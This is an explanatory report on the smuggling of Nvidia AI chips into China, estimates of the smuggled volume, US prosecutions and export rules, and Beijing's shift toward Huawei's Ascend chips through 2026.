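Huang has called the export controls a failure because they encourage China to build its own chips. The controls also seem to be failing more directly, since black-market dealers can advertise banned chips on social media and let customers try them out. The profits give smugglers a reason to replace any route that the authorities close. A distributor told the FT that "given the huge profit, arbitrators [presumably arbitrageurs] will always find a way."

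The other view is that export controls can work without stopping every chip. Buyers paid 50% more, which on this view is a measure of the controls' effect. They also got no help from Nvidia and could rarely order as many chips as an American laboratory could.

Choosing between the two views requires an estimate of the whole trade, which Epoch AI made in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had left legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025. It also multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the likely sales of each, which gave a median of about 700,000. The table compares the combined result with earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and by ChinaTalk. All figures are in H100-equivalents,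 with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| Period | Earlier estimates | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3mn) |
| Total to the end of 2025 | CNAS and ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3mn) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6mn) |

ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's method for counting dealers, so the agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it appears. Epoch AI also used the FT's report on Gate of the Era to decide how large a dealer could be, so its estimate can't independently confirm the FT's. The main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI thought that public cases might cover anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent of all smuggling. Those cases come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly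 nine-tenths of which come from the Supermicro case and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 had gone to China.

If the median is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, increasing the total by roughly half. That is hard to reconcile with a claim that the controls were nearly watertight. But the same estimate puts smuggled chips at about 3 per cent of the world's computing power, so China had only about 9 per cent even with them. Smuggling had clearly not closed the gap between China and the rest of the world, though the controls don't explain all of that gap.

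### Prosecutions

In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and director of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that the men had a Southeast Asian company order servers as if for its own use. The company allegedly received the servers through Taiwan, and a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

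The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas to fool Supermicro's own compliance staff. According to prosecutors, security cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers on to the replicas before a government inspection.

The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5bn of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510mn worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, at the start of the period that Wu and Olcott covered. If $510mn was Supermicro's price, a 50 per cent mark-up would have made those servers worth about $765mn on the black market. So either the FT's contracts covered many of the same servers, or the trade was worth well over $1bn. Epoch AI could not determine the overlap, although Supermicro's products were popular with the FT's dealers, including Gate of the Era.

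Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026) wrote in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

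In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in a Houston case over at least $160mn of Nvidia H100s and H200s that Hsu and others had exported or tried to export since October 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Epoch AI counted only 1,776 of Hsu's chips as having reached China, perhaps a third of what $160mn would buy. In a related scheme, workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN", and paperwork described the chips as generic computer parts. The authorities seized more than $50mn in Nvidia technology and cash.

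Prosecutors have kept finding the same methods. In another March 2026 case, the U.S. Department of Justice accused three people of ordering servers in the names of Thai companies. In October 2026, authorities arrested the owner of a California company over $300mn of servers that allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork (Uko, 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*).

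Chinese records also support the FT's account of the demand. Tax invoices showed that Sharetronic, which sells and rents AI servers, had obtained about 300 servers with banned Nvidia chips and sold them to a subsidiary for $92mn, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. That is a tiny number, but the purchases continued after the H20's return.

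### Prices and the new rules

Prices give some support to the view that enforcement raises costs. In late 2025 a B300 server cost about 4mn yuan in China, close to its American list price of $550,000. The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026) reported that the price had reached about 7mn yuan, or $1mn, by April 2026, and attributed the rise to Liaw's arrest, tighter enforcement and strong demand. At that price $1bn buys about 8,000 chips. Demand could explain part of the increase, but the timing fits a crackdown on supply. The low premium in late 2025 suggests that smuggling had worked fairly well until then.

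Wu and Olcott had reported that the Commerce Department might restrict chip exports to countries such as Thailand as early as September 2025. The restrictions did not come until 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Companies with American parent companies are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

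The rule also covers renting computing power from data centres abroad, which Chinese companies could generally do without smuggling chips. Epoch AI left this out of its estimates because it was mostly legal. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide significant computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have Chinese parent companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives a threshold equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

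Some routes remain harder to police. A CBS News investigation found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained advanced Nvidia chips and that some had leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A sale within the United States is not an export, so the seller may not need a licence. The new rule singles out five countries, none of them in Europe, where distributors in the FT's investigation said they already had other routes.

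## China's turn from Nvidia to Huawei, August 2025 to 2026

From the summer of 2025, Chinese companies that wanted Nvidia chips had to satisfy Beijing as well as Washington. Soon after the United States let Nvidia sell the H20 again, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to pause their orders during a national security review, according to Tomás in *China aims to triple AI chip output*. The FT then reported a series of stricter measures, most of which Beijing never announced.

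### The order on the RTX Pro 6000D

On 17 September 2025 Zijing Wu, Cheng Leng and Tim Bradshaw reported in the FT that the CAC, which also reviews AI models, had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. Nvidia had designed the workstation chip, which could also run AI models, to stay within US limits. According to Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025), the FT had three sources. Several companies had planned to order tens of thousands of the chips and had begun testing them with Nvidia's server suppliers.

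The FT's first version referred to "all" Nvidia AI chips. The FT removed that reference, and Bloomberg had to correct its summary of the story. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) appeared later the same day and attributed the narrower order to people familiar with the matter. Some of them may also have been the FT's sources, but Bloomberg had at least satisfied itself that the order existed.

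One person told the FT that regulators had summoned Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu, which all design AI chips, and asked how their products compared with those Nvidia sold in China. According to the passage quoted in *Nvidia and China; EU and rare earth magnets; US-China* (Bishop, 2025), the regulators concluded that Chinese chips were comparable to or better than the Nvidia products that export controls allowed.

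Judged by specifications alone, this was reasonable. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about five times the H20's arithmetic speed and four-fifths of its memory speed, and the RTX Pro 6000D's memory is about a third as fast as the H20's. But specifications don't cover how many chips Huawei could supply, or software and reliability, and DeepSeek had recently failed to train a model on Ascend chips.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in London that he was "disappointed with what I see" and that Nvidia could serve a market only if the country wanted it to. He had already advised financial analysts to leave China out of their forecasts, because sales there depended on talks between the US and Chinese governments.

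### The H200 and the approved supplier list

The H200 was harder for Beijing to refuse, since Chinese companies could train large models on it. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported that President Trump agreed to its sale on 8 December 2025 and said Xi Jinping had responded favourably when told. But two people told the FT that regulators were discussing limited access, under which buyers would probably have to apply for the chips and explain why Chinese suppliers couldn't meet their needs. Officials had not made a final decision. Trivium China's *China thinks twice about allowing imports of advanced Nvidia chips* (2025) quoted the FT's account and predicted that Beijing would not let in H200s on a large scale.

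Beijing had already begun to steer public money towards Chinese chips. *中国将国产人工智能芯片首次纳入政府采购目录* (Wu, 2025) reported on 10 December that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had added AI processors from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese groups to its list of approved suppliers. The list guides purchases by government agencies, public institutions and state-owned companies, which spend billions a year on computer products. The ministry had previously used it to replace AMD and Intel processors and Microsoft's Windows.

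Wu had two sources for the addition. The list was not public, but several agencies and state companies had received it, and it was their first written instruction to favour Chinese AI chips. An executive at a state-owned financial institution told her the firm had set aside 100mn yuan ($14mn) for such chips that year, but most of those it had bought were idle. The firm had built its trading models for Nvidia hardware, and moving them to Huawei's meant rewriting code in an unfamiliar language. A Chinese policymaker called the growing pains unavoidable.

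A later decision makes Wu's report more credible but doesn't quite confirm it. In May 2026 two official security bodies certified nine Chinese AI chips for state buyers under a separate approval system, according to Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*. The list included Huawei's chips but not Cambricon's, possibly because submission was voluntary.

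### Blocks at customs

Makers of circuit boards and other parts for Nvidia's H200 had paused production because Chinese customs officials were blocking the finished chips, the FT reported on 16 January 2026, citing two people. According to a summary by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, *Nvidia suppliers halt H200 output after China blocks chip shipments* (2026), Nvidia had expected more than 1mn Chinese orders, and its suppliers had worked around the clock to prepare for deliveries as early as March.

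The Sunday Guardian's *Nvidia H200 chip parts suppliers halt output after China blocks shipments* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the pause in H200 parts production. Two days earlier, Reuters had reported the reason for the pause. Customs authorities had told border officials not to admit the chips, and government officials had warned technology companies to buy them only when "absolutely necessary", according to All About Industries' *H200 in China*. In March the FT reported that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and moved the manufacturing capacity to Vera Rubin, its next generation of chips (The Standard's *Nvidia halts China bound H200 output*).

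The two governments had also set conditions that were nearly impossible to meet together. Beijing had told companies to use Nvidia chips only overseas, while US regulators required Chinese customers to use them only in China, according to one of the sources for the Financial Times' *Huawei’s AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China*, published around 1 May 2026.

Later that month Wu and Michael Acton reported that Chinese customs had banned a gaming card, the RTX 5090D V2, on 15 May, while Huang was in Beijing with Trump. Nvidia had made the card for Chinese gamers and 3D animators. Chinese laboratories and AI developers also bought it, because of its Blackwell design, and used it to train small language models and run inference. According to Zakomoldina's *China blacklisted another Nvidia gaming chip during Huang's visit*, the FT had a copy of the customs document and two sources. The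 H20 and H200 were already on the list of banned goods.

The document makes this the best supported of the FT's reports on the restrictions. Wccftech's *China Slams the Door on NVIDIA’s RTX 5090 D v2* also cited Chinese board makers who said customs had told them the card could not enter the country. The authorities had not published a formal notice or a legal reason when The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports* appeared.

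### H200 deliveries in 2026

Beijing later let in some H200s, much as the FT's sources had described in December. After the May summit, about ten Chinese companies reportedly had US licences to buy up to 75,000 each, according to the technology market research firm Counterpoint Research. Deliveries were still negligible in mid-July (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). By 19 August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's US allowance higher, at up to 100,000 chips, and reported that most of these had to stay outside the mainland and that Beijing was deciding on imports case by case.

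In late August Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China, Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*. It then sold $2.4bn of licensed chips there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive the week before, replacing Huang, said that shipments had stopped and that Nvidia had no current plans for more. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

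At an assumed price of $25,000, $2.4bn would buy about 96,000 H200s, less than a tenth of the orders Nvidia had expected in January. Another 600,000 or so were reportedly in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia can't have counted most of those as sold during the quarter, because $2.4bn for 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each. Nvidia already had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the start of the year, according to Quartz, so the stockpile is less surprising, even after the production halt in March.

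### More plants and a Chinese lithography machine

The restrictions would have left Chinese companies short of chips unless Chinese factories could make many more. On 27 August 2025 the FT reported a plan to triple China's output of AI processors in 2026. One plant dedicated to Huawei's chips would start production by the end of 2025, and two more would follow in 2026. At full capacity, the three could produce more than SMIC's existing comparable lines. TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025) noted that SMIC also planned to double its capacity for 7-nanometre chips, the most advanced that China was mass-producing.

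The FT could not establish who would own the three plants, and Huawei denied that it planned to build its own. The denial does not contradict the rest of the report, because another company could own a plant that produces only for Huawei.

Additional plants need more machines, and the hardest to replace are the lithography machines that print circuits on to silicon. In September 2025 the FT reported that SMIC was testing a deep-ultraviolet machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. Such a machine shines a 193-nanometre laser through a patterned plate called a mask. Lenses shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size and project it on to a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. A chemical developer then washes away part of the coating, and the factory etches the exposed silicon or adds material to it. The factory repeats the process for dozens of layers, and each must line up with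 those below to within a few nanometres.

The best deep-ultraviolet machines focus finer detail by putting water between the lens and the wafer, but a single exposure still can't print lines much closer together than about 76 nanometres, measured centre to centre. SMIC's 7-nanometre process needs lines about 40 nanometres apart. The "7" is a trade name and no longer matches the size of any part of the chip. SMIC therefore splits a fine pattern across two or more rounds of printing and etching. Each round takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, so the factory makes fewer working chips than it could with extreme-ultraviolet machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes those machines, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China.

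SMIC mostly relies on ASML for its deep-ultraviolet machines too, so a Chinese replacement would protect it against tighter controls but wouldn't immediately improve its chips. A new lithography machine tends to need a year or more of adjustment before a factory can depend on it, so the test had little effect on how many chips China could make in 2026.

Nobody has published a complete count of Chinese AI chip output for 2026, but the available figures suggest it will fall short of tripling. Chinese companies delivered 1.65mn AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, so tripling would mean about 5mn. The research firm TrendForce estimated that Chinese suppliers and internet companies' in-house designs would raise their combined share of China's AI server market from 66 to 79 per cent in 2026. It had also forecast that the country's high-end AI chip market would grow by more than 60 per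 cent. If both forecasts were roughly right, sales of Chinese chips would nearly double. However, the FT's sources described factory plans, and plants that open late in a year add little to that year's sales.

### The Ascend 950PR and Huawei's clusters

Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to reach about $12bn in 2026, up from $7.5bn in 2025, the Financial Times reported around 1 May. Huawei based the forecast on orders it had already received, most of them for the Ascend 950PR, which had entered mass production in March. The FT had two sources, and Huawei did not respond to its request for comment.

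Huawei aimed the 950PR at inference partly because inference is easier than training and partly because it expected AI agents to increase demand for inference. The chip's design is especially well suited to the first stage of inference, when a model reads the user's prompt. All the words are available at once, so the chip can process them together and keep its arithmetic units busy. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. This second stage needs fast memory because the chip has to fetch the parameters it needs from memory again for each token.

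The 950PR is mainly for the first stage, called prefill, and for recommendation systems such as those that choose videos for an app. Huawei could therefore use cheaper memory, which moves about 1.6 terabytes of data a second, a third as much as the H200's. A related chip, the 950DT, is meant for the second stage and for training, and its memory moves about 4 terabytes a second. Huawei planned to launch the 950DT in the fourth quarter of 2026. The company designed the memory for both chips itself because US rules restrict sales of the fastest memory to China.

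Huawei's chips still lagged Nvidia's best by at least two generations, according to the FT. Huawei compensates by connecting many of them with fast links to work on the same task. Its CloudMatrix 384, from 2025, contains 384 Ascend 910Cs. Each has about a third of the arithmetic speed of a Blackwell chip in Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 cabinet, but there are more than five times as many, so the whole system is about 1.7 times as fast. It also uses nearly four times as much electricity. This is less of a problem for China than for many countries, and Wu reported in December 2025 that the government had increased subsidies that cut energy bills by up to half for some of China's largest data centres.

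The method works well only if the chips can exchange data quickly enough (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 of these linked systems, which it calls supernodes, to over 370 customers. But using several chips where Nvidia would use one is awkward for a company that can't get enough chips made. In September 2026 Huawei admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

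Software also remains a weakness. Developers told the FT that CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, was improving but still hard to use, which raised their costs. Huawei counted 5,270 monthly active developers for its AI chips in September 2026, few for a company trying to replace Nvidia across China.

### Huawei's sales against the forecast

Huawei does not usually publish its AI chip revenue, so outsiders can't yet check the $12bn forecast directly. The shortage is good evidence that the orders were real, but also means Huawei's revenue depends on how many chips SMIC and the new plants can deliver. Tom's Hardware put Huawei's 2025 shipments at about 812,000 chips, or roughly $9,200 each on revenue of $7.5bn. At the same average price, Huawei would have to ship about 1.3mn chips in 2026 to reach $12bn.

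This is much lower than a forecast that reportedly influenced Trump's decision on the H200. US officials thought Huawei could produce several million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Adds Huawei, Cambricon AI Chips to Procurement List*. In June 2025 they had estimated only 200,000 for that year. Their first estimate seems to have been far too low and the second too high, unless Huawei's prices have fallen sharply.

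The forecast that Huawei would take the largest share of the market has held up better. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said in autumn 2026 that Ascend chips had overtaken Nvidia's in Chinese sales. He relied on Huawei's own data, but the claim is plausible because revenue of $12bn a year averages $3bn a quarter, more than Nvidia earned from licensed chips in China even in the quarter when the H200s arrived.

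*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports TrendForce's June estimate that foreign suppliers' share of the AI server market would fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026. Six months earlier, TrendForce had expected imports to keep about 30 per cent of the high-end market. The exact shares are uncertain. Tom's Hardware put Chinese companies' share of shipments in 2025 at 41 per cent, whereas TrendForce's figures imply 66 per cent when in-house chips are included. But the foreign share has clearly fallen. In an interview quoted by *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), Huang said that Nvidia had held about 95 per cent before the export controls.

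### Why Beijing restricts Nvidia

Bishop suggested on the day of the CAC's order in September 2025 that Beijing might want to reserve the market for Chinese chipmakers, or might be refusing weak chips to get Washington to offer better ones. In the second case, he thought Beijing might want the B30A, a reduced Blackwell chip that Nvidia was developing for China, or easier access to high-bandwidth memory. Promising large chip orders as part of a trade deal could have helped persuade Trump.

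Events over the following months fit the bargaining explanation fairly well. Beijing rejected the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, and Washington offered the H200 less than three months after the CAC's order. The ban on the gaming card came during Trump's visit, and Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town* suggested that the ban might signal that China didn't need weakened American chips. The first sizeable H200 shipments followed that summer. But the timing doesn't show that Beijing planned the concession, because the US officials' high estimate of Huawei's output gave Washington a separate reason to approve the H200.

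Beijing blocked the H200 at the border after winning access to it. If it had mainly been bargaining, it would probably have bought the chip in bulk. Xi had told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that China should build an "independent, controllable" system of AI hardware and software, as Bishop noted. The ministry added Chinese chips to its supplier list before Trump approved the H200, so the list can't have been a response to his offer. State computing hubs had orders to get more than half their chips from Chinese makers, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by Tomás. On his way home in May 2026, Trump also said that China had "decided not" to approve the H200 because it wanted to develop its own technology, though it suited him to blame Beijing because his own government had already licensed the sales.

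The pattern of H200 imports also looks more like protection. Buyers had to justify their need, the largest internet companies received about 10,000 chips each, and most of the rest stayed outside the mainland. That eases the shortage somewhat without letting Nvidia take many of Huawei's customers. The security review of the H20 may reflect a further motive, but security worries alone would hardly explain why officials let the biggest companies have any H200s.

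The two explanations can both be partly true, since a government that wants its own chip industry can refuse foreign chips without losing much and still accept a better offer. Under a test Bishop proposed, the market would really be closed if Trump approved the B30A or a full Blackwell chip and Beijing still refused to let companies buy it in bulk. The H200 was a weaker test, and Beijing mostly refused that chip.
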